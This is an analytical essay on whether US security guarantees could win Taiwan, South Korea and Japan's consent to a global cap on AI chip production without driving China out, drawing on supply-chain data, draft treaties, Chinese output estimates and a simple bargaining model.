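# US security guarantees as payment for a cap on AI chips, and whether China would still join

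## What a chip cap is and why security guarantees enter the bargain

A chip cap is an agreed ceiling on how many AI accelerators, or how much total computing power in them, the world's factories may make in a year. An AI accelerator is a processor built for training and running large AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre chips or Huawei's Ascend. Firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan ("the three producers" from here on) make most of the world's advanced chips and memory and much of the equipment behind them, so a worldwide cap would need the consent of their governments. All three look to the United States for their defence, and Washington could offer stronger security commitments in exchange for that consent. But those commitments are aimed largely at China, which makes its own accelerators and would also have to join the cap, so offering them may make Beijing less willing to agree.

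Most people who propose limits on AI hardware fear that developers will build systems nobody can control. They focus on chips because chips are easy to count, and the factories that make advanced ones cost billions of dollars and are visible in satellite photographs. New training methods are harder to limit because they can spread by email.

### What a cap would limit

Negotiators would first have to decide whether to cap the number of chips or their total computing power. If they capped output at a million chips a year, and each new generation of chips ran twice as fast as the last, the computing power produced each year would still double with every generation. A cap on computing power avoids this problem but needs a standard unit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the "H100-equivalent",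 the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision.

A cap on yearly chip production eventually limits the total stock too, because chips wear out. If factories are allowed to make C H100-equivalents a year and each chip lasts L years, the world can hold at most C × L once the chips made before the cap have worn out. For illustration, a cap of one million a year and a lifespan of four years would limit the stock to four million. Until the older chips wear out, whoever already owns the most of them keeps the lead.

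A chip cap differs from a limit on training runs, though the names are easily confused. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed computation threshold. This would restrict how developers use their chips, regardless of how many chips exist. The draft by Scher and colleagues also centres on a training limit. It would ban runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOP) and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

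The two limits are linked because the more chips a government has, the faster it could break the training limit. By Scher and colleagues' figures, reaching the banned level would take two years with 16 H100s, about twelve days with 1,000, and under three hours with 100,000. A government with a very large stock could abandon a training ban and finish a forbidden run before anyone else reacted. A production ceiling keeps stocks smaller and gives others more time to react, which is why an agreement about training also includes rules for chip factories.

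Export controls differ from a cap because they govern who may buy chips and leave the quantity to the market. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), US Commerce Department officials had drafted rules by March that would require American permission for nearly all exports of AI accelerators, to any country, though they might still change or drop them. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a batch of export-control bills, while Congress also considered the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop the diversion of US chips to China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes these moves and argues that such controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. Washington can impose export controls without Beijing's consent, which it would need for a worldwide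 cap.

### Who controls the supply chain

American firms dominate the first step, design. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and its main rivals, such as AMD and Google, are also American. So the United States can regulate this step under its own law.

The next step needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Manufacturers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the most advanced chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. A cap would therefore need the Dutch government's consent, although it is hard to see why the Dutch would value an American security promise about the Pacific. Japan's importance in the supply chain comes mostly from products used alongside these machines. Japanese firms supply light-sensitive coatings, silicon wafers, and the tools that apply the coatings and inspect the patterns.

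The next step is fabricating the logic chip, the main processor, and Taiwan has no substitute for this. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) estimates that about 90% of the most advanced logic chips are made on the island. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. Most AI chips are made with versions of its five-nanometre process, which perhaps two or three plants can run, according to If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for a ban on superintelligent AI. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, but Taipei has called a 40% shift of capacity impossible. As of May 2026, TSMC was running one of its six planned plants in Arizona.

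South Korea's leverage comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it working. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, and the American company Micron makes much of the rest.

Packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC also dominates this step, with a technique called CoWoS, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, finds no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. China has leverage earlier in the supply chain because Chinese companies are almost the only suppliers of gallium and germanium, two minerals that chipmakers need. The Stimson Center notes that Chinese germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024.

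Enforcement looks practical because there are so few plants. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a regime in which inspectors follow each chip from fabrication to its final data centre and stop production at any plant they cannot track. It concludes that nobody today could build a secret factory capable of making frontier AI chips. The same concentration also gives Taipei and Seoul a veto each, because no other government could close the gap if either rejected the cap.

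### What the published drafts provide

The draft that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 comes closest to a chip cap. MIRI is an American research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, the United States and China would jointly lead a coalition, and other countries would join later. A technical body would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Article VI also allows an Executive Council to cap total annual production at a level that lets owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but it does not require a cap or specify a number.

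The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus, so neither could set a ceiling without the other. The Council would also have to unanimously approve sales of chipmaking equipment between member countries, and the draft restricts research into better chip fabrication. A foreign body with a Chinese veto would therefore decide whether TSMC could buy its next EUV machine, and perhaps how many accelerators it could make with it.

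If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* shares much of this text but spreads power more widely. Its council has fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and takes most decisions by majority. Article VI halts production at plants that inspectors cannot monitor but sets no annual ceiling on production at other plants. The commentary adds that governments could ban all production of new AI chips, in effect a cap of zero, if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. It acknowledges that a ban would also sacrifice everything those chips could have done in harmless uses.

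Neither text offers the producers a defence guarantee as a reason to join. Scher and colleagues list "security" and access to AI infrastructure as benefits that might encourage participation, with economic sanctions as a fallback for states reluctant to join, but they don't specify who would protect whom, or from what. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft covers all fifteen articles without mentioning a promise to defend a member from invasion. The incentive both commentaries spell out is that members could keep making and owning AI chips, under supervision, without other states moving to stop them. For Taiwan, which already makes most AI chips, this would mean being allowed to continue doing so.

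The bargain, consent to a cap in exchange for American protection, is hypothetical. No published draft contains it, and no government has proposed it.

### Why the price might be security

There are still reasons to expect security guarantees to come up, especially for Taiwan. Many Taiwanese and American analysts believe that the island's chip industry helps protect it, because the United States could not let the factories be destroyed or fall into Chinese hands. They call this the "silicon shield". The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Building a Silicon Consensus between the United States and Its Allies* makes the same point about TSMC, adds that China relies on TSMC's chips too, and proposes a "technology security alliance" between Washington and Taipei. If the shield is real, a cap on Taiwan's most valuable product would reduce its revenue and make it somewhat less safe, and Taipei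 could reasonably ask for a security guarantee in return.

A cap on AI accelerators might remove only some of Taiwan's protection, because TSMC could still make processors for phones, cars and ordinary computers, which the world would still need. No one knows how much protection Taiwan would lose, but the Taiwanese are already worried about it. The Stimson Center reports that Washington's forceful campaign to move chipmaking to America has lowered Taiwanese trust in the United States and raised doubts about whether chipmaking protects the island.

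In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, suggested that Taiwan was considering moving half of its chip production to the United States in exchange for "some kind of security guarantee". Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that Taiwan had no such plan and denied that the Americans had raised the condition in trade talks, as Ars Technica reported in *Taiwan rejects Trump's demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025). The two governments reached a trade agreement in January 2026, and the US Commerce Department's fact sheet lists at least $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies in the United States and at least $250 billion of credit guarantees from Taiwan.

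The episode is only a loose parallel, since Lutnick wanted to relocate production and a cap would restrict it. But it does show that a senior American official thought the exchange natural, and that Taipei turned down a vague guarantee in return for half its chip industry. A guarantee offered in return for a cap would probably have to be more definite.

The case is weaker for South Korea and Japan. Their safety does not rest on chips in the same way, and both already have defence treaties with the United States. They might well prefer money, market access or a share of whatever output the cap allowed. South Korea also worries about more than invasion. CSIS's *How AI Cooperation Can Save the U.S.-ROK Trade Talks* describes it as facing frequent cyber and economic coercion from both North Korea and China. China would view a US promise to help against North Korean missiles very differently from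 a promise to help in a war over Taiwan.

### What Washington already promises, and what it could add

The United States and Japan signed their present security treaty in 1960. In Article V, each declares that it would act against an armed attack on either country in territory Japan administers. The 1953 treaty with South Korea contains a similar pledge. Under both treaties, each country responds according to its own constitutional processes, so neither treaty automatically commits the United States to war. The tens of thousands of American troops stationed in the two countries give the pledges weight, as does extended deterrence, the promise to defend another country, with nuclear weapons if necessary, to deter attacks on it.

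Taiwan has no such treaty. It had one from 1954, but the United States ended it after recognising the government in Beijing in 1979. The Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed that year, commits the United States to provide Taiwan with defensive arms, to treat any attempt to settle the island's future by force as a matter of grave concern, and to maintain its own capacity to resist such an attempt. It does not commit the United States to use that capacity. Successive administrations have deliberately left open whether they would, a practice known as strategic ambiguity. It is meant to make Beijing fear an American response without making Taipei so certain of one that it might declare independence. President Biden said more than once that American forces would defend the island, and each time his officials said that the policy had not changed.

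A security inducement is a US defence commitment, arms sale or deployment offered in return for consent to the cap. It would have to add to all this. The table lists the main forms from weakest to strongest.

| Form of inducement | Japan and South Korea today | Taiwan today |
|---|---|---|
| Restated pledge | Routine in summit statements | Periodic reaffirmation of the Taiwan Relations Act |
| Arms sale | Regular purchases of advanced US weapons | Sales under the Act, with one package held up in 2026 |
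| Deployment of US forces | Large permanent bases | No US bases since 1979 |
| Nuclear consultation | Standing talks with Tokyo since 2010 and with Seoul, in a dedicated group, since 2023 | None |
| Explicit promise to defend Taiwan | Does not apply: both have treaties of their own | None: strategic ambiguity |

The ranking is rough. A large missile sale may do more for Taiwan's defence than even a very strong statement in a speech, because a later president can take back a promise more easily than missiles. The table still shows that Tokyo and Seoul already have most of what Washington can give, so a new offer to them would be incremental, such as another missile battery or a larger say in nuclear planning. Taiwan has much less, so Washington could offer it much more, but Taiwan is also where Beijing objects most.

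### Taiwan's signature

Beijing's objection goes back to the Chinese civil war. In 1949 the Communists took the mainland and founded the People's Republic of China, while the defeated government of the Republic of China withdrew to Taiwan, where its successors still govern. The People's Republic has never ruled Taiwan, but it claims the island as Chinese territory and treats its status as a domestic matter. In 2005 it passed a law authorising "non-peaceful means" to prevent secession. The United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, a word American diplomats chose because it does not imply agreement. About a dozen states have formal diplomatic relations with Taipei.

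Beijing regards an American guarantee to Taiwan as interference in a Chinese province, whatever the guarantee is payment for. Taiwan's participation in a cap would be a problem even without a guarantee. Because treaties are signed by governments, Taipei would be acting as a sovereign state if it signed alongside the others, and Beijing would almost certainly refuse to sign the same document. Beijing could claim to sign on Taiwan's behalf, but it does not control Taiwan's chip factories, and Taipei would not accept a cap imposed that way.

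Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that Taiwan could adhere to a chip agreement without signing it. Their model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a recognised party to that treaty, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

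Taiwan's adherence to the nuclear treaty is a useful precedent, but a weaker one than they suggest. The Republic of China signed the treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the United Nations, so they are wrong to write that Taiwan follows it without having signed. The later arrangement preserved obligations Taipei had already accepted, and Taiwan has no such earlier commitment on chips. Taiwan would also give up more under a chip cap. It had no nuclear arsenal to lose, but a cap would restrain its most important industry. Under the MIRI model, Beijing would hold a veto on the council overseeing the cap, and Taipei would have no seat.

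Other workarounds exist. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a few weeks after China joined as a state. In December 2025 the United States launched the Pax Silica Declaration, a partnership to secure the AI supply chain whose signatories include Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Taiwan is not a signatory, according to the Stimson Center, though it may be the most indispensable partner. It instead endorsed the declaration in January 2026 through a separate joint statement with Washington.

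Arrangements of this kind last because they stay technical and avoid the question of sovereignty. A US security guarantee would make that harder. Beijing might tolerate inspectors in Taiwanese chip plants under a carefully worded side agreement, but much less readily if the United States promised to defend Taiwan in return for Taipei's acceptance.

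## How much a cap depends on China

Chinese firms make AI accelerators in growing numbers. If they made none, the other producing countries could cap world output without China. Whether a cap needs China's consent therefore depends on how much computing power those firms produce and how quickly they could expand if everyone else stopped.

### What Chinese firms produce

The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used for AI. It expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, their total computing power would equal that of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence ranges, that figure reaches only 6%.

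Other estimates are hard to compare because they count different things. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that Huawei aims to make up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, in 2026. The newest Ascends use two compute dies each, so that could mean only about 800,000 finished accelerators. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, counts every Chinese designer and expects 2.12 million high-end accelerators, more than half of them Huawei's. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites a forecast of 5 million high-end AI chips shipped in China this year, but this probably includes imports. The same article cites IDC, a market research firm, as reporting that Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, or 34% of the market, and Huawei shipped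 572,000. This implies a market of about 2 million chips in six months, with some 740,000 from other suppliers.

Those other suppliers are numerous, but together they add much less computing power than Huawei. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attributes to Huawei about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese designers have supplied so far. If Huawei's share is similar this year, all Chinese designers will produce roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5% of Nvidia's output.

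Forecasters have underestimated Huawei's chip production before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and called that assumption very aggressive. Epoch AI now believes Huawei made about that many. But the paper's conclusion that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia still holds, because Nvidia is growing too. Even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the total computing power of its chips would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

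China's share of the chips already in use is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. This excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. ChinaTalk includes both and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Smuggling is especially hard to measure. ChinaTalk's central estimate is 452,000, while Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About a million of ChinaTalk's total is in foreign data centres, where other governments could cut it off, which would leave China with about 1.8 million at home.

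### What limits Chinese output

Memory is currently the tightest limit. Of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects this year, only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half will use slower, more ordinary memory. The rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before US controls took effect or have smuggled in since. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. After that, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that has only begun to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory.

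The processors themselves are less of a bottleneck than they used to be. Huawei built many of its earlier Ascends from a stockpile of more than 2.9 million TSMC dies, acquired despite export controls, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Huawei now relies more on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projected in 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It also projected that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month.

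SMIC gets far fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does, and it needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. TSMC takes about three months on similar processes. Huawei also has to share SMIC's capacity with rivals such as Cambricon. Cambricon faces the same memory shortage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

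Lithography will probably take longest to fix. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which costs more and lowers yields. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced machines before 2030 and expects TSMC to keep fitting about twice as many transistors into the same area. Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports, however, that the company's next flagship, once planned for late 2027, will now go on sale in the first quarter.

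### The arithmetic of a holdout

Suppose, for illustration, that a cap holds output outside China at 100 units of computing power a year. China stays out, starts at 5 units a year and doubles its output every year. After four years it makes 80 units a year, and after five it makes 160, more than all the countries under the cap combined. The cap would have slowed the world for a few years and then put China in the lead.

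The starting figure of 5 is about right, as the estimates above show, but the growth rate is more doubtful. The table below sets Nvidia's 2026 output of 23 million H100-equivalents at 100 units and converts Epoch AI's projections for Huawei to the same scale.

| Path for Chinese output | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: doubling every year | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Huawei, all sources of memory | 4 | No central estimate | No estimate |
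| Huawei, Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory only | 0.5 | 4 | 52 to 78 (optimistic case) |
| Huawei, with smuggled memory at ten times the domestic supply | Not modelled | 48 | No estimate |

Huawei's output could stay almost flat until 2028, because Chinese-made memory would first have to replace the foreign stockpile. It could then grow very fast. In the optimistic case, it reaches 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, roughly doubling every year from this year's 880,000. One more doubling would take Huawei past 100 units in 2031. But this case assumes that Chinese factories will be starting 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, well above the 1.4 million in some estimates. The smuggling case would need more than $40 billion of contraband memory in one year, which Epoch AI calls implausible.

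These figures leave out chips from the other Chinese designers, which would raise China's total. They also leave out Google's accelerators and other non-Chinese rivals to Nvidia's chips, which would raise the 100.

How soon a Chinese holdout could overtake the cap depends heavily on when the cap begins. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to approach 100 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. If the cap began then and held output at that level, the optimistic figure for Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 percent of it. People who fear advanced AI would want an early, low cap, which a Chinese holdout could overtake soonest.

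A production cap also does nothing about chips China already has. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans a data centre with at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest accelerators, or about 80,000 H100-equivalents. By the figures in MIRI's draft agreement, such a cluster could reach the banned level of training in under four hours. The cluster might perform worse in practice, since DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Still, China could break a training limit without building another factory. Keeping up with the largest American developers would be much harder and would require China to produce more chips.

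### Enforcing a cap without China

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could enforce a halt to superintelligence research without every country joining, if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Outsiders could not buy new chips or the machines to make them, and their existing chips would wear out. Members would gather their own chips in monitored data centres so that outsiders could not rent them in secret, and would forbid their citizens to help banned projects abroad. If an outsider still came close to building superintelligence, the coalition would move from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling the hardware.

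This is a good argument about most countries, because a government with no chip industry could not replace its stock. But the MIRI team assumes that the United States and China will both be founding members. It says that countries with very large numbers of chips must join, and that if the leading country stopped alone, the second would most likely catch up. The argument was not meant to cover a Chinese refusal, and several of its steps fail in that case.

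China's chips would wear out, but SMIC and CXMT could help replace them. The team also admits that better algorithms could erode the coalition's advantage in computing power, and expects this to take a "compute-poor rogue state" many years. China has more than a million H100-equivalents and some of the world's best AI developers, so it might need less time. The final step, force, would mean attacking data centres in a country with nuclear weapons. The team cites Iran and North Korea as precedents, but both are far weaker than China, and North Korea still managed to build nuclear weapons.

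Denial could still end the legal sales that put 678,000 Nvidia accelerators into China in six months, and close the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. According to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), Washington has already extended its controls to some of these centres. Smuggling would also become much harder if inspectors tracked every new chip and memory stack from the factory.

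A coalition could also restrict more equipment. Current export controls do not cover many of the machines for stacking and bonding chips, which China needs for both high-bandwidth memory and LogicFolding. The suppliers include Besi in the Netherlands, EV Group in Austria and DISCO in Japan. According to Epoch AI, Chinese buyers accounted for about 27% of Besi's sales in early 2025 and 45% at the end of that year. Stopping such sales might keep Huawei well below the optimistic path. But Japan would have to tighten an embargo on a powerful neighbour, and it might want more protection in return.

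An embargo could not remove the factories and machines that China already has, and it would give Chinese companies a protected home market. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* claims that years of controls have made China's industry more self-sufficient. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in saying so, and Epoch AI concludes that controls have made it far harder and slower for Huawei to compete. Both could be true, because an embargo gives Chinese firms a strong reason to build substitutes while withholding the tools they need to do it quickly.

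In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country without approved safeguards on AI development. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take an active part, because the supply chain runs through them. He thinks the safeguards body behind the agreement would more likely begin without China than with it.

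Belfield admits that his plan could encourage smuggling and home-grown supply chains, create an unfair divide between countries, and look hostile to China. He replies that current export controls already shut China out, while his agreement would let it regain access by proving that its safeguards work. That is a fair reply, but his agreement is an export control, not a cap. It works because chips go out of date, so a country cut off today falls behind as better chips arrive elsewhere. A cap would slow the growth in computing power outside China, so exclusion would hurt less than under Belfield's agreement.

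A cap without China could therefore probably last a few years, and perhaps longer with a strict embargo. The MIRI team thinks that learning to control superintelligence may take years, so the delay could be valuable. A cap meant to last into the 2030s would need China to join. The cap might need China sooner for political reasons, because American companies would complain of being held back while Huawei expanded, even if Huawei's output were still small.

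### What China would gain and lose

Beijing's first possible gain from a cap is safety. If advanced AI is as dangerous as the cap's supporters believe, a system built in California could harm China as easily as one built in Shenzhen. This gives Beijing a reason to join only if Chinese leaders share that belief.

The second gain for China is a slower American build-up, which doesn't depend on any view about AI risk. Nvidia now produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. Epoch AI projects that the gap will be about 100 times in 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. If a cap froze both countries' output in 2026, the gap would stay at about 25 times. For at least the next two years, then, China could be better placed under a cap than in an open race.

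A ratio of 25 to 1 is still a bad ratio for China to accept in a treaty. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and a cap on new chips would make their lead harder to overcome. China is also already short of chips, and TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes a widening gap between demand and supply. Equal percentage limits would hold China to a small allowance while its companies were still trying to meet demand at home.

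The cap would also stall an industry that Beijing has spent years building. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year and is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) quotes industry observers who call the switch to Chinese chips irreversible whatever Washington does. SMIC would keep some of its business, since it also makes chips that a cap on accelerators would not cover. But Huawei hopes to replace Nvidia in accelerators, first in China and then abroad.

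Whether a freeze appeals to Chinese leaders depends largely on whose forecast they believe. If they expect the gap to widen, a freeze protects them from falling further behind, but if they expect the surge in Chinese memory to arrive by 2030, it stops them just as they start to catch up. Forecasts of quick self-sufficiency have also been wrong. KrASIA's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer* reports that the research firm Bernstein predicted Nvidia's share of the Chinese market would fall to 8% in 2026. IDC put it at 34% for the first half.

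The terms could also change China's decision. A cap that let Chinese output grow while American output stayed flat would remove much of China's objection to having its disadvantage locked in, and relief from export controls might do the same. China could also hope to stay outside the agreement and expand while others held back, but only for as long as the United States kept a cap that China had refused.

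## The bargaining problem in theory

Whether one package could satisfy both China and the three producers depends on how much a stronger American guarantee would help the producers and how much it would harm China.

### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why the steps one country takes for its own safety often make others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but governments have few options that harmless. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could cut off German trade and seize German colonies. Germany therefore had reason to fear them whatever the British intended.

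Promises to defend other countries can have the same effect. After the First World War, France had promised to defend allies in Eastern Europe, but it could do so only by attacking Germany from the west. A French army strong enough to do that could also have attacked for any other reason. Jervis saw a milder version of the problem in the American threat to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. In a war over Taiwan, many of the American aircraft and missiles that could break a Chinese blockade could also hit ports and bases on the mainland.

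A government that offers a security guarantee tends to overlook that a rival may feel threatened by it. When senators questioned Secretary of State Dean Acheson about the NATO treaty in 1949, he said it was aimed solely at armed aggression. Any nation that felt targeted, he added, should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". By this reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was proof of Soviet guilt. Jervis considers this a mistake, because a government with no plans to attack may still fear its rival's arms. If the rival mistakes that fear for hostility, both sides will arm further.

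The dilemma fits Taiwan imperfectly. In its pure form, both sides are content to leave things as they are, but Beijing wants to take control of Taiwan eventually and reserves the right to use force. It would object to an American guarantee partly because it fears American forces near its coast, and partly because the guarantee might stop it from taking the island. Reassurance can ease the fear about American forces but does little to change Beijing's aim. Jervis also warned against treating an ambitious state as a merely fearful one. British governments did this in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances, with disastrous results.

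Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether others can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. If defending is easier, a country can make itself much safer while making its neighbour only slightly less safe, and the neighbour can make up the loss cheaply. If others can recognise defensive measures, a country can protect itself without threatening anyone, and others can infer something about its intentions from the weapons it chooses. Jervis thought that a clear difference between defensive and offensive measures "comes close to abolishing" the dilemma.

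Jervis considered a weapon purely defensive if it could keep an enemy out but could not enter the enemy's land. Fortifications and warning systems meet this test, but many weapons are harder to classify. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, a seemingly defensive weapon, to cover the battlefield. Jervis accepted such examples but replied that some weapons are almost entirely defensive and many others are clearly more one than the other.

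By this test, sea mines and short-range air defences on Taiwan would threaten China less than long-range American missiles in Japan. But even sea mines would obstruct an invasion that Beijing claims the right to launch, so choosing weapons carefully would reduce Beijing's objection without removing it. Washington's choice is also limited, because a country that has promised to defend another may need offensive forces to do it. American forces would have to cross the Pacific and fight close to the Chinese coast.

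### Alliances that hold the ally back

An alliance can also make the rival safer if a great power uses it to restrain a reckless partner. The historian Paul Schroeder developed this idea in *Alliances, 1815–1945*, a 1976 essay reprinted in 2004, which describes alliances as "tools of management" as well as weapons of power. For example, Bismarck's 1879 alliance with Austria-Hungary protected Vienna against Russia and gave Berlin some influence over what Vienna did in the Balkans.

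In *Powerplay* (2009), Victor Cha finds the same motive behind the American alliances in East Asia. In the early 1950s Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, wanted to retake the mainland, and South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, talked openly of marching north. Washington valued both men as anti-communists but feared they would drag it into a war. It did not want to abandon them either, because American officials believed if one small country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. Cha argues that Truman and Eisenhower therefore made each man dependent on American aid, which they could threaten to withhold. One-to-one alliances gave Washington more control than an Asian version of NATO would have.

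In *Powerplay*, the transcript of a 2016 talk about Cha's book of the same name, Cha and Myers give the example of Eisenhower refusing to approve a shipment of planes to Chiang until Chiang promised to stop funding guerrillas in Burma who were raiding China. This kind of pressure did not always work, but when it did, the People's Republic benefited from an alliance meant to contain it. Washington also wanted control over Japan, though no Japanese leader was trying to win back lost territory.

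Today Beijing would most like Washington to prevent a Taiwanese declaration of independence or a South Korean nuclear bomb. China would gain from a new guarantee that made either less likely. But Washington already discourages both, so a guarantee would give Beijing a new reason to join a cap only if it restrained Taipei or Seoul further.

Restraining an ally also depends on being able to withdraw support. A promise firm enough to win Taipei's consent to the cap would make it harder for Washington to threaten withdrawal. Germany's alliance with Austria had once helped it restrain Austria, but in July 1914 Germany secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia, and the alliance helped turn a Balkan quarrel into a European war.

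### Two joining conditions

A simple model with two parties, China and one producer such as Taiwan, can combine these effects. Each party's joining condition is that it must be at least as well off inside the agreement as outside it.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Guarantee that Washington adds beyond what it would give without a cap |
| a | Value of each unit of s to the producer |
| c | Cost of the cap to the producer |
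| m | Other compensation to the producer, such as money or market access |
| b | China's net gain from the cap itself |
| p | Payments to China, such as relief from export controls |
| r | Value to China of extra restraint on the ally |
| h | Harm to China from each unit of s |

The producer joins if a·s + m ≥ c, and China joins if b + p + r ≥ h·s. The producer therefore needs a guarantee of at least (c − m)/a, while China will tolerate one of at most (b + p + r)/h. A deal exists only if the first number is no larger than the second:

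(c − m)/a ≤ (b + p + r)/h

Only s appears in both conditions, so the model doesn't require comparing a Taiwanese gain with a Chinese loss. It assumes that s is zero or more. If China would lose from the cap even without a new guarantee, and nothing offset the loss, it would stay out. The model also leaves out a condition for the United States, which would have to think the cap worth the money and the added risk of war.

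Jervis's argument about defensive weapons concerns h, how much a guarantee threatens China. When a guarantee protects the producer without threatening China, a is high and h is low, which makes both the producer and China more willing to accept a deal.

Exchanges of this kind are common. Turney (2017) models unequal alliances as a trade in which the weaker partner gains security guarantees and the stronger one gains reach in its foreign policy. A bargain over chips would also be issue linkage, in which agreement on one subject depends on concessions in another. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), argues that most international disputes are complex enough to allow such links and side payments. He concludes that because war is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting.

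That conclusion does not carry over easily to a chip cap. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, and this waste guarantees that a better settlement exists. If they fail to agree on a cap, the loss is less obvious, especially to a government that does not fear advanced AI. It is quite possible that no acceptable bargain exists.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a = 2, c = 8, b = 6 and h = 2, and that m, p and r are all zero. The producer loses 8 from the cap, so it needs four units of guarantee (s = 4) to make up for the loss. Four units would harm China by 8, more than the 6 it gains from the cap, so China will tolerate at most three. Three units are worth 6 to the producer, which is less than it loses from the cap, so there is no deal.

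| Change to the example | Least the producer accepts | Most China tolerates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | No deal |
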